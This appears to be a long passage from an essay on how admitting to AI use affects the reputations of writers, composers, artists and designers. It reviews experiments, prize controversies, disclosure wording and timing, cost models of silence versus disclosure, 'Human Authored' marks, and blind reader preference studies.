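| Invented example | Before the admission | After it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown creator | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Famous creator, same fall | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Famous creator given the benefit of the doubt | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Famous creator held to a higher standard | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

A famous creator whose rating drops from 6.0 to 5.2 loses as much as an unknown creator whose rating drops from 4.5 to 3.7, but still rates 1.5 points higher. If audiences judge the famous creator more harshly and the rating falls to 4.8, it is still above the unknown creator's starting point. Comparing only the final ratings would suggest that fame helped, even though it made the fall worse in the second case.

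The same fall in ratings can also hurt an unknown writer more than a famous one. If a literary agency takes on only writers it rates at 4 or above, the unknown writer would lose a contract after a fall of 0.8 points, but the famous writer would not. Whether fame seems to protect a writer also depends on the measure. A fall of 0.8 is 13% of the famous writer's 6.0 but 18% of the unknown writer's 4.5, so a researcher would find some protection by comparing percentages and none by comparing points.

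In *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, Messer (2024) distinguishes admiration, which people feel for exceptional skill, from fame, which comes from success in the art market. An artist could lose much of that admiration and still sell work.

### Hans Zimmer and a first-year student

Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent tested the two predictions in research they published in *Academy of Management Discoveries*. Participants heard a short piece of music, supposedly from the soundtrack of a forthcoming video game. The researchers told some of them that Hans Zimmer, the Oscar-winning film composer, had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. They also told some people in each group that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology", and did not mention AI to the rest. Benegal, who has a background in jazz and classical piano, had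 in fact composed the piece, as Carnevale explained in an interview that Nickels published as *Should Artists Admit They Use AI?*

Florida International University's *AI may boost productivity* (2026) reports that participants who heard about the AI thought substantially less of the composer's reputation and creative competence, whichever of the two composers' names they had seen.

Participants credited Zimmer with more of the music and assumed that the student had relied more heavily on AI, although the researchers had described the AI's role in the same words for both. Carnevale says this extra credit was not enough to offset the damage to Zimmer's reputation.

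This is slightly puzzling, because if people object to AI in proportion to how much of the work they think it did, Zimmer should have lost less than the student. Perhaps both predictions are right and the effects roughly cancelled out, because participants assumed that Zimmer had used little AI but judged him more severely for using any. Or perhaps the mere mention of AI causes most of the loss, and the amount used hardly matters. The researchers did not vary how much AI the composer used, so their results fit either explanation.

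Zimmer's ratings may also have fallen slightly less than the other composer's without the experiment detecting it. Detecting a difference between two falls takes many more participants than detecting a fall. Suppose that admitting AI use lowers an unknown composer's ratings by 0.3 standard deviations and a famous composer's by half as much. With participants split evenly among the four versions, researchers would need about 630 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average fall, and about 5,700 for the same chance of detecting that the famous composer's fall was smaller. Carnevale reports that both composers' ratings fell, which is strong evidence against complete protection but much weaker evidence against partial protection.

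The experiment also used Zimmer alone to represent famous creators. Florida International University notes that he has said he would not use AI to compose. Participants who remembered this might have doubted the description or thought him a hypocrite, reactions that a celebrity who had never taken a position would not provoke. Zimmer also differs from a first-year student in age, training and experience. To isolate the effect of fame, researchers would have to compare him with an equally accomplished but little-known composer, then repeat the comparison with several other famous names.

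The ratings also measure only immediate reactions. A long career might help most over the following year, when admirers return to the film scores they already love, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### The award-winning advertising employee

In the team's other experiment, participants read about an advertising agency employee who had won industry awards and whose colleagues often came to them for ideas. One group read that the employee used AI for creative work, and a second that the employee used it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling meetings. A third group read that the employee refused to use AI, believing that creativity should come from a person's own thoughts and experiences. A fourth group read nothing about AI.

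Admitting to using AI for creative work harmed the employee's reputation. Participants were also less willing to seek out a colleague who relied on AI, according to Florida International University. Admitting to using it for administrative tasks did less harm, but still some. That harm is hard to justify, since booking a meeting doesn't involve coming up with ideas. People may have suspected that someone who uses a chatbot to schedule meetings also uses it to write slogans.

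Refusing to use AI earned the employee no more esteem than saying nothing about it, most likely because participants already assumed that an award-winning employee had come up with the ideas personally. A believable refusal might earn more esteem if AI use becomes so common that people suspect everyone of it.

Every participant in this experiment read about a star, so it cannot show whether a star loses less than a beginner. It does show that awards and admiring colleagues do not prevent a loss, even in a business where people don't expect a slogan to express deep personal feeling.

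The researchers attributed the damage to a loss of authenticity, because participants doubted that the creativity was really the employee's own. Raj and colleagues prefer the same explanation for the penalty on stories. Carnevale therefore advises creators to show more of how they work, and cites Benegal's suggestion that demonstrating the creative process live will become more valuable. This is good advice for pianists, but it is less useful to novelists because few readers would watch someone write for an hour.

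### When the work keeps its rating and the creator does not

People can think less of a creator without thinking less of the work. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* describes three experiments and a field survey with this result. Creators had worked with either an AI or another person on projects that included chair designs, startup pitches and advertisements. Evaluators did not reliably prefer the work of either kind of partnership. But they thought that creators who had worked with AI had put in less effort, and so judged them less competent and less warm. They also trusted these creators less and were less inclined to see them as leaders.

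In many label experiments, the alternative to AI is a person working alone, so the AI label also implies that the person did only part of the work. McGuire's creators had a partner whether or not AI was involved. This may be why the work's rating didn't fall here, whereas the ratings of Raj and colleagues' stories did. It also means that the creators' loss cannot be due just to having had help. Novelists routinely thank their editors for restructuring a book, and readers think no worse of them, but they may think worse of Ajay Chowdhury, who has used ChatGPT for some of the same work.

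McGuire's evaluators included managers, investors and AI developers as well as the general public. Those who knew more about AI, such as the developers, were less harsh on creators who used it. A creator's audience may therefore matter more than their fame, at least if some audiences barely object to AI.

The loss of esteem extends to ordinary jobs. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* describes four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. People who used AI at work expected others to consider them less competent and less motivated, and others did. These judgements also affected how people assessed job candidates. The practical harm falls mainly on newcomers, who are nearly always applying for something, such as a job, an agent or a first contract. A stranger's slightly lower opinion matters less to Zimmer, who does not need that stranger to hire him.

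Messer's results count against one part of the argument that fame protects creators. In three experiments with 560 people in total, viewers considered artists who worked with AI more creative, presumably because the method was new, but also less authentic. The loss of authenticity had the larger effect, so viewers admired these artists less overall. Even if people give a famous artist the benefit of the doubt by seeing their AI use as innovative, they may still admire the artist less.

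### Rank, institutions and prizes

Very few researchers have varied a person's standing and their AI use in the same experiment. In one such experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code. Each piece carried a randomly chosen label presenting its author as a junior or very senior engineer, and a note stating whether the author had used AI.

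The engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it. They also rated the junior author as less competent, by 0.18 points on a standardised scale. AI use lowered perceived competence by an estimated 0.03 points, with a margin of error from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. Seniority made no measurable difference to the effect of AI.

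Senior engineers were therefore rated higher whatever the note said about AI, but the note did not clearly lower ratings, so the study can't show whether rank reduces a penalty for using AI. The note probably had no clear effect because 97.8% of the participants used AI to generate code themselves. Butler and colleagues point to an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers who had not adopted AI marked AI-assisted engineers down by 0.46 standard deviations, while reviewers who had adopted it marked them down by only 0.02. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the note. The study is also a poor guide to how readers judge fiction, because people don't read code for the author's inner life.

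Gai and colleagues found that the penalty varied with the author's gender, and they warned that compulsory disclosure could harm already disadvantaged groups. If low standing can increase the penalty, high standing might reduce it, but findings about gender may not apply to fame. Cheong and colleagues, however, found no significant difference by gender or race when they tested a news article.

Rank also affects how colleagues treat people. Across more than two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of facing strong resistance than junior ones. Butler and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a third of this gap comes from reviewers being kinder to the same code when a senior person wrote it. Much of the rest may reflect real differences in the work. Famous writers are probably treated more leniently for similar reasons. A publisher who believes Horowitz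 may be slightly swayed by his fame, but has also seen him deliver novels for decades.

An institution's status may make its use of AI more acceptable. Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) asked 578 people to rate how morally acceptable it was for a human, a computer program or an AI to perform tasks such as diagnosing cancer. AI was less acceptable than a human, but more acceptable in high-status organisations than in low-status ones. A famous museum might similarly make AI art more acceptable. However, a museum's status doesn't reassure people that an artist hasn't cheated or that a model's training data wasn't stolen in the way that a leading hospital's status reassures them that its machines work.

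A test using pictures was less encouraging. Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology of art at ETH Zurich, and colleagues told participants that some AI-generated images had won praise, found buyers or appeared in exhibitions. As Bara explains in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, this did not make the images more morally acceptable to people who had learned how the technology works. In another of the team's experiments, people who read a short explanation of how an image generator learns from existing art found its pictures less morally acceptable but just as attractive. Each experiment had only 100 participants, so the team could have missed a modest effect of prestige. The prestige also belonged to the images, whereas a famous artist has admirers who may want to come to the artist's defense.

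### Tokarczuk and Horowitz

Olga Tokarczuk's case is the closest literary parallel to the Zimmer experiment. She was one of the most highly regarded novelists, and she had earned that reputation without chatbots, since she received her Nobel Prize three years before ChatGPT came out. Even so, she faced a backlash in May 2026 for saying she had asked a chatbot what music her characters would listen to.

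The Nobel did not protect her from the criticism and probably attracted some of it. If an unknown novelist had said the same thing at a library reading, hardly anyone outside the room would have heard about it. Experiments don't measure this disadvantage of fame because each participant hears about Zimmer and the student equally often.

Tokarczuk later insisted that she used AI only for research, but whether that is true depends on what counts as research. Finding out which songs Polish radio played in 1985 counts, while deciding that a lonely dentist would love one of them is part of creating the character. The question she described falls between the two, since answering it requires some idea of the character. Her defenders can fairly compare it to asking a friend who knows a lot about music, and her critics can fairly reply that a machine supplied a small piece of characterisation. Neither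 description involves a machine writing the author's sentences, as Mia Ballard's readers suspected in her case.

Tokarczuk's critics also could not take away the honours that mattered most to her career. The Swedish Academy has never revoked a Nobel Prize in Literature. A newcomer's honours are mostly still to come, and judges and publishers can withhold a longlisting or a first contract without much explanation. Sales and reviews of a later Tokarczuk novel could not show by themselves how much the row had harmed her, because nobody knows how the same book would have done without it.

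Horowitz's use of AI is easier to defend than Tokarczuk's. Readers can see exactly what AI contributed to his scene set in 1933, and most would not care whether he got the name of Croydon Aerodrome from a chatbot or an encyclopaedia. His admission seems to have caused less anger than hers. If so, prestige is unlikely to be the reason, because Tokarczuk has more of it.

Genre might explain some of the difference. Messer found that AI use did less damage when viewers thought a picture had a commercial purpose, as with stock images. If the same is true of books, readers may expect less personal expression from a thriller than from a literary novel, and so feel less let down when a thriller writer uses a chatbot. Tokarczuk would then face a higher standard because she writes literary fiction, regardless of her fame.

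The Goncourt academy dropped Thélyson Orélien's debut while it could still choose another book. Philippe Jaenada admitted using AI a day after he won the prize, when the academy had already voted. The contrast looks like the best evidence of a double standard in favour of established writers, but the academy did not face the same decision in both cases.

### Artists who became famous with AI

Refik Anadol is known for using AI, so he has never had to confess to it. In November 2022 the Museum of Modern Art in New York showed his *Unsupervised* on a huge screen in its lobby. A model trained on images of the museum's collection generated constantly shifting colours and shapes. The museum later added the work to its collection, a strong endorsement. The critic Jerry Saltz dismissed it as a glorified lava lamp.

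Saltz complained that the work was shallow, as critics have always complained about popular spectacles. He was not accusing Anadol of deceiving anyone. The artists who protested against Christie's AI auction objected to how the models were trained, but Anadol's piece still made up more than a third of the sale's total. His buyers are mostly not the people who protest against such sales, so he can lose esteem among illustrators while doing very well with collectors.

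Carnevale suggested in the interview that audiences might have different expectations of someone who had worked with AI from the start. Anadol fits that description, and his buyers do not expect him to have painted his work, whereas readers expect a novelist to have written the novel. His success is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an admired painter who began to use an image generator in secret, or even openly.

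His method is also unusual, in that his Guggenheim Bilbao show used his studio's own data. Messer found that viewers objected less when they learned that an artist had trained a model on a carefully chosen set of images than when the artist had typed prompts into a standard generator. That might help explain why the Bilbao show drew less backlash than Johnny Sheridan's in Belfast, whether or not fame played a part.

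Es Devlin is a slightly better test, because she was a celebrated stage designer long before image generators existed. The National Portrait Gallery showed her AI-generated portraits in June 2026 with little backlash. Her fame may have protected her, but so may the gallery's prestige, and a single exhibition is weak evidence in any case.

### Why these cases cannot isolate fame

Tokarczuk and Falade differ in much more than fame. The famous writers mostly described using AI for research or ideas, whereas the newcomers were suspected of using it to write their prose, or of being dishonest about how they wrote it. A rare exception is Rie Qudan, the Japanese novelist who said after winning a major prize that her book contained some of a chatbot's wording.

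How a creator used AI probably matters a good deal. In Messer's experiments, viewers minded AI less when an artist had used it to find an idea than when the artist had used it to work out the picture's layout and composition. Messer argues that using AI for ideas makes people doubt where the inspiration came from, while using it for execution makes them doubt that the artist was in control. If a famous writer admits to using AI only for research and gets a mild reaction, an unknown writer might have got the same reaction.

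Using AI for ideas is not always the safer choice. *Better Late Than Early* reports eight main and four supplementary experiments with 5,272 people in total. It shows that people considered creators less creative when they brought in AI's recommendations at the beginning of the work than at the end. This seems to contradict Messer, but the two may involve different kinds of late use. Asking for recommendations on a nearly finished piece leaves the creator in charge, unlike letting a machine arrange the picture. If so, a novelist might do best to consult a chatbot only after finishing a draft. Tokarczuk's question about music could count against her because a writer would normally ask it while a character was still taking shape.

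News coverage exaggerates the contrast between famous and unknown writers. A Nobel laureate's remark about using a chatbot is news even if the use was trivial. An unknown writer who uses ChatGPT for minor research makes the news only if someone suspects something far worse or a large sum of money is involved. The reported cases would therefore pair famous people with minor uses and unknown people with serious accusations even if audiences treated everyone the same. A fair comparison would have to include unknown writers who disclosed similar minor use and lost nothing.

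Publishers also have more to lose by dropping a famous author. In the earlier invented example, a publisher did better to drop a novel once the chance of a proven scandal passed 5%, which is the book's expected earnings divided by the cost of the scandal. Suppose a star's novel would earn £2 million and the scandal, being bigger news, would cost £5 million. The threshold would then be 40%, eight times as high, even if readers thought no better of the star. If the cost of a scandal rose in proportion to earnings, the threshold would stay at 5% and the star would get no extra protection.

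Established writers can also point to work that predates capable chatbots, an advantage that has little to do with admiration. Horowitz published novels for decades before chatbots could write decent prose, so nobody can reasonably claim that he is unable to write one himself. If a detector flagged a new novel of his, he could run one from 2005 through the same software for comparison, though a clean result for the old book would make the new one look more suspicious.

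A writer starting out now has no published work from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to compare with new work, but may have schoolwork or stories that can be dated to before then. Fewer debut novelists will have even those as the years pass.

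## Whether the description and timing of disclosure matter

Even a debut novelist can choose whether to mention using a chatbot, how to describe what it did, and when to disclose it. Experiments give some support to the common-sense view that all three choices matter, though less than a worried author might hope. On that view, "AI corrected my commas" sounds better than "AI wrote my first draft", and an author who says either before publication looks more honest than one whom a reader catches afterwards.

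### How much the AI did

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest experiment on degrees of AI use. The researchers collected 407 short essays and stories by Americans recruited online. Some people wrote alone, some drafted the text themselves and had ChatGPT polish it, and others let ChatGPT write the first draft and then told it what to change. Another 786 people each rated six pieces out of five stars. About half of these raters were told how the writer had used ChatGPT, and the rest were not.

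Raters who knew that ChatGPT had written the first draft gave lower marks to both essays and stories. Knowing that it had only polished the text lowered raters' marks for stories but made no clear difference to essays. Telling raters that a writer had used no AI did not raise marks, and Carnevale similarly found that denying AI use brings no gain.

Light use of AI therefore seems safer for essays, but the evidence is weaker for fiction. Among raters who were confident in their own writing, disclosure lowered ratings by 0.18 stars for AI-polished stories and 0.26 for AI-generated ones, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Raj and colleagues' readers likewise marked stories down as much for a person using AI as for AI alone. A polished essay still makes its author's argument, but the wording is a large part of why people read stories.

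Most of the penalty for generated text came from raters who knew little about ChatGPT, while the penalty for polished stories came mainly from raters who knew it well. Perhaps experienced users know that "polishing" can mean rewriting every sentence.

In August 2023, Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for creative projects, began requiring creators to disclose AI use. A newer analysis, *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026), used data on real payments to compare 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after. Relative to the change in other projects, those involving AI raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers after the rule. Among projects that disclosed AI use, those in which AI had produced most of the output raised roughly 55% less than the others.

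The 39.8% does not isolate the effect of revealing hidden AI use. Before the rule, a project counted as involving AI only if its title or description contained a word such as "ChatGPT" or "machine learning", so backers could already have read about the AI. Some of these projects were also products that contain AI, rather than works made with it, such as a comic with generated pictures. Opinion of AI may also have worsened that year for reasons unrelated to Kickstarter.

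Wang and Liang also ran an experiment on the degree of AI use, in which 69 people read about a project with either light or heavy AI involvement. Their willingness to pledge money averaged 4.6 out of 7 for light use and 1.9 for heavy use, mostly because heavy use made the creator seem less competent. That gap is much larger than any in the fiction studies. One reason may be that the researchers asked participants how much AI the project involved just before asking whether they would pledge, which must have drawn their attention to the AI use.

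Some readers accept even heavy use of AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant who learned that AI had contributed 60% of a story said it would have felt shallow without the AI's parts. Other participants were comfortable with AI that supported the author without replacing the author's intent. A percentage alone does not show whether AI supported the author or replaced the author's intent.

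### Calling it a tool or an artist

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry picture of a fictional man, for $432,500, having expected $10,000 at most. Christie's publicity described it as "not the product of a human mind". Obvious, a collective of three Frenchmen, had produced the portrait with a model trained on some 15,000 historical portraits and signed it with a formula from the algorithm.

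Many people had contributed, including the painters of the 15,000 portraits and Robbie Barrat, a teenage programmer whose freely shared code Obvious had used. Barrat received none of the money. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the sale as its case study. It found that people who thought of the AI as more humanlike held it more responsible for the artwork and divided the credit differently among the humans involved.

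The researchers then described the AI to some participants as a tool the artist used, and to others as something more like an artist itself. Participants who read the humanlike description gave the artist a smaller share of the responsibility and the technologists behind the system a larger one. An author who thanks ChatGPT as a "collaborator" may therefore get less credit than one who writes "I used ChatGPT".

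How people assign credit for a work can differ from how they rate it, though. Raj and colleagues' attempts to humanise the AI had no reliable effect on how much readers marked a story down. Calling AI a tool does not remove the penalty either. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, Jussupow and colleagues had people rate images that were all credited to a professional designer, who was said to have either used traditional software or collaborated with "a generative AI tool". The AI description lowered quality ratings by about 0.9 points out of 10.

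Other features of the wording may matter more. In three further experiments with 64 to 67 people each, Wang and Liang rewrote real Kickstarter disclosures. Willingness to pledge rose from 3.2 to 4.8 out of 7 when the statement explained specifically what AI had done, and from 2.7 to 4.3 when it sounded personal and candid. Willingness fell from 4.6 to 3.2 when the statement was very enthusiastic about AI, because people suspected that the creator was exaggerating what the technology could do.

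News readers also seem to want detail. About two-thirds of the participants in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred a detailed statement of AI use to a single line, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of reading more. But the researchers describe a trade-off between readers' desire for this information and their trust in the work once they have it.

The safest disclosure is probably dull and exact. "I asked ChatGPT which airport served London in 1933" leaves a hostile reader little to imagine, while "I embraced AI throughout my creative journey" could describe almost anything.

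### Who reveals it, and when

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how admitting to AI use affects trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that trust fell every time. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when they disclosed using AI. Even people who often used AI themselves were less trusting after a disclosure.

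Schilke and Reimann found that trust still declined with softer statements, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had checked its output. These are about the mildest uses an author could admit to, so disclosure may reduce trust however it is worded. However, the experiments measured trust in a person, not opinions of the work.

Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. Schilke called this "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". That makes sense because an exposed creator appears to have done two things wrong, using AI and hiding it, so the finding fits proven cases better than disputed ones. Mia Ballard denies using AI, so her readers have to decide whether she had anything to disclose.

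Less is known about timing. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of how people guess who made a picture, cites earlier research in which people rated images without knowing who made them, then lowered their ratings when they learned that AI had made them. But a late revelation usually differs from an early admission in more than timing, because it tends to come from someone other than the creator and to follow a period of silence. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would need cases in which creators disclosed their AI use late but before anyone exposed it.

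In January 2024, Rie Qudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious literary awards, for *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*. Although nobody had accused her of using AI, she then told reporters that about 5% of the book consisted of sentences ChatGPT had generated, which she had used verbatim. The remark made news around the world, and some people thought her use of ChatGPT was unfair to novelists who write every word themselves.

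Qudan later explained that the generated sentences were the replies of a chatbot that a character consults in the story. This matters a good deal, because giving a fictional chatbot a real chatbot's words is closer to quoting a newspaper in a novel than to having a machine write the narration. Keiichiro Hirano, one of the prize's judges, publicly defended the book on similar grounds. Qudan kept the award.

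Her "5%" was an honest answer to how much of the book was AI text, but it left out where that text appeared, which mattered more. If she had begun by mentioning the fictional chatbot, newspapers might have had very little to report. Her case also shows that late disclosure need not be ruinous, at least when the AI use turns out to be visible in the book and easy to defend.

### Whether silence is cheaper

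An author deciding whether to speak faces a gamble. Let d be the cost of disclosing AI use, e the cost of exposure by someone else, and p the probability of exposure. Disclosure costs d for certain. Silence costs nothing unless someone exposes the author, so its average cost is p × e. Silence is cheaper when:

p × e < d

Put another way, silence is cheaper when p is below d / e. If exposure would cost five times as much as disclosure, an author who cares only about money should keep quiet as long as the chance of exposure is under 20%. These invented cases show how much the answer depends on the author's position:

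| Invented case | Cost of disclosure (d) | Cost of exposure (e) | Chance of exposure (p) | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published romance that nobody checks | £2,000 | £10,000 | 5% | £500 | Silence |
| Novel in the running for a big prize | £2,000 | £50,000 | 40% | £20,000 | Disclosure |
| Debut whose agent rejects all AI use | £50,000 | £50,000 | 40% | £20,000 | Silence |

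The debut is the most troubling case. Its author loses the contract whether they admit using AI or are found out, so the loss from disclosure (d) equals the loss from exposure (e). Silence therefore has the lower expected loss unless exposure is certain. An agent who treats candid and deceitful authors the same gives them no financial reason to be candid. Coral Hart's advice to keep quiet is cynical, but it is financially correct for an author in this position.

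The probability of exposure, p, depends on the chance that someone checks the book and the chance that the check succeeds. Few people run an obscure novel through a detector, but if a novel wins a prize, strangers are likely to do so within days. The risk also grows over time because a book published now will still be available when detectors are better. A 3% chance of exposure each year adds up to about 46% over 20 years, though exposure long after publication may do less harm.

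New rules could raise p further. Since August 2026 the European Union has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Existing systems had until 2 December to comply. Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by adding an invisible statistical watermark to text from Claude models that support it. The watermark can survive copying and light editing, but heavy rewriting makes it harder to detect. It can also appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only edited or translated.

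Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, work out a fuller version of the gamble for platforms such as YouTube. In their model, a work with an AI label keeps a fraction f of its value. If the creator hides the AI use and the platform detects it, the audience also loses trust, and the work keeps only f × k, where k is another fraction. Setting aside any fine, the cost of disclosure is 1 − f and the cost of exposure is 1 − f × k, so hiding pays when:

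p × (1 − f × k) < 1 − f

The researchers illustrate the model with a 60% chance of detection and a k of 0.8. At those values, creators do better to hide their use of AI if labelling lowers the work's value to the audience by more than about 23%. Creators with more tolerant audiences disclose, and those with the most hostile audiences may avoid AI. With a 6% penalty like the one Raj and colleagues measured, creators would do better to disclose.

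Wu and colleagues conclude that compulsory disclosure makes AI use more visible but always reduces creators' total earnings. They assume in their model that a person wrongly flagged for using AI can correct the error through an appeal that costs nothing, but Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's drafts did not clear her so easily.

Both calculations leave out the reader, who may be entitled to know about the AI use, and any promises the author has made. An author whose contract forbids AI, or who has told an agent that no AI was involved, no longer has two permissible options, however small p is. Exposure also harms other people, including translators, foreign publishers, and human writers who then come under suspicion. Disclosure does not fully protect an author either, and it did not help Steven Rosenbaum much that his acknowledgements mentioned AI.

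The American painter Luke Stoffel openly says he wrote his comic memoir, *How to Win One Million Dollars and $#!T Glitter*, with AI. In *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist* (Stoffel, 2026), he recounts that the book won a Benjamin Franklin Award from the Independent Book Publishers Association, whose three judges had read his disclosure. But he writes that agents and publishers "vanish" as soon as he shows them how he works. Some readers said in reviews that they felt scammed, though AI may not have been the only reason, since the book's first page includes a promise to "lie, cheat, and steal".

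Stoffel is dyslexic and could not afford an editor. He describes the AI as a copy editor, brainstorming partner and early reader. When he ran his own article on the subject through a detector, it was rated 82% AI-generated. He disputes the result, saying that the ideas and argument were his and that he used the AI to fix punctuation and debate structure. His account and the score may both be accurate if the AI changed more than he noticed.

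This is only his side of the story, and agents turn down most authors for reasons unrelated to AI. Disclosure also helped him get an article about his book into *Fortune*, which self-published memoirists seldom manage, because the article depended on his having used AI and admitted it. For a few authors d may even be negative, though the novelty will wear off as more of them disclose their use of AI.

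### What readers and writers think needs disclosing

The calculation treats disclosure as all or nothing, but few people would expect an author to report every spelling correction. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 Americans to each consider one imaginary situation, as either the reader or the writer, and say whether the writer needed to disclose the AI use.

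Both groups were more likely to want disclosure when the writer had used the AI's words with few changes, and when the writer could not have produced something comparable alone. By that standard, Horowitz hardly needs to mention his factual queries. The case for disclosure is stronger for the AI sentences Qudan used verbatim, even though a fictional chatbot speaks them.

Readers and writers disagreed most about texts in which the AI had taken the lead. For these texts, the odds that a writer considered disclosure necessary were about 80% lower than the odds for a reader. If 80% of readers considered it necessary, for example, roughly 45% of writers would. The gap almost disappeared when the writer had steered the AI towards a definite plan. Steering made readers less concerned about disclosure and writers slightly more so, perhaps because directing every step made the AI's involvement harder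 for writers to forget.

This is a problem for any system that relies on voluntary disclosure, because writers feel least obliged to disclose in the cases readers most want to know about. However, the participants were only imagining themselves as writers, and a novelist with a contract at stake might be even more reluctant.

The amount of effort made no measurable difference to whether people wanted to know about the AI. Effort does seem to affect how good a work looks, since Jussupow and colleagues found that a belief that less effort had gone into AI images largely explained their lower ratings. Jason Allen's 624 prompts might make his picture more impressive, but people would still expect him to mention Midjourney. Whether the text was meant to entertain, to teach or to help someone assess the writer also made no clear difference, so readers apparently want disclosure for fiction too.

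### How a label changes the work itself

*The Indirect Disclosure Effect* suggests that expecting disclosure can change how people make a work, contrary to the assumption behind disclosure rules that a label only describes the finished work. In the first of its two experiments, design students used an image generator to make two pictures on the theme "What is beauty?" They were told to assume that viewers would know about the AI only for the second picture. For the first, many aimed for realism and tried to remove the generator's mistakes. For the second, more of them made surreal pictures that looked like AI art, and more let the generator supply the idea.

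Every student made the pictures in the same order, so practice or boredom could explain part of the change. The second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 120 designers to different conditions. Rhine-Main Universities reports that designers who expected a panel of laypeople to learn about the AI wrote prompts with 31.9% fewer words and reported 13.9% less effort than those who expected the panel not to know. People found their pictures more original but less appealing. When designers expected a panel experienced with image generators, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

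The researchers think the designers held back because they feared that a lay audience would not recognise their contribution. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that they held back. Before the experiment, Jussupow and colleagues predicted that designers would expect disclosure to make their images seem less creative, but the results did not support this. The experiment had about 30 people in each group, so it could also have missed a moderate effect of the expert panel.

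Nobody has yet shown that novelists behave this way, and a novelist has far more invested in a book than a designer has in a picture made for an online study. But if they do, a plain "made with AI" label could lead to books that contain more AI writing. An author who would have rewritten every generated paragraph might leave them alone, since the label would be the same either way. A label describing the author's own contribution would give the author a reason to contribute more.

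### "Human authored" marks

Some authors' societies label books written by people rather than those made with AI. The Authors Guild in the United States offers a "Human Authored" certification, which allows minor uses of AI such as checking spelling and grammar. In Britain, the Society of Authors has launched a logo for the same purpose, as Wall reports in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*. Wall, who researches contemporary reading at the University of Liverpool, welcomes the logo as a way to let buyers know what they are paying for, but warns that widespread distrust pushes AI use further into secrecy.

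These marks spare AI users from having to disclose their use of AI, which is sensible given the penalty for disclosing it. They may not increase sales much yet, since Li and colleagues' raters gave no extra credit for AI-free writing, but a believable mark should become more valuable as AI books multiply.

Buyers may not believe the Guild's certification, which Stoffel points out runs on the honour system. A false claim is easy to make, and an author who already plans to hide AI use has a reason to make it. The mark does make exposure worse for that author, who will have lied in print and cannot plead that nobody asked, so it increases e in the calculation without changing p. Schilke and Reimann argue in University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a disclosure rule if an organisation enforces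 it strictly, but strict enforcement would mean relying on fallible detectors.

A successful "human-written" logo would also make readers suspicious of books without one. A novelist who let a chatbot smooth three paragraphs might feel obliged to decline the logo, while a less careful one might put it on a book that was half AI-generated.

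## Whether good work is forgiven, and what buyers do

In blind evaluations, where people judge a work without knowing who or what made it, they often prefer the AI version. This seems to support a prediction often made by people who defend AI writing, that readers will stop minding it once it is good enough. But blind evaluations don't test whether readers would forgive a story after learning that a chatbot wrote it. People may also conclude that a story had a human author because they loved it.

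### Preferences when nobody knows the source

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had to write up to 450 words in the style of a celebrated author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Writers and models got the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no deadline. The writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged unlabelled pairs of one human and one AI passage. The writers never judged their own work.

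The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of one author at a time. They did this for 30 living authors and repeated the comparison. The first column of figures converts the study's odds ratios into percentages:

| Share choosing the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, judging quality | 27% | 58% |
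| Trained writers, judging style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, judging quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, judging style | 51% | 80% |

General readers slightly preferred the AI passages for quality even before fine-tuning, but the trained writers strongly preferred human work until the model was fine-tuned on the work of the author it was imitating.

The trained writers may not have been judging entirely blind, since they may have recognised chatbot writing and marked it down for that reason. The more confidently the detector Pangram classed a prompted passage as AI, the less they liked it. Clichés accounted for part of this, but the writers may simply dislike clichés. Fine-tuning removed most of the telltale habits, and Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, compared with 97% of the prompted ones.

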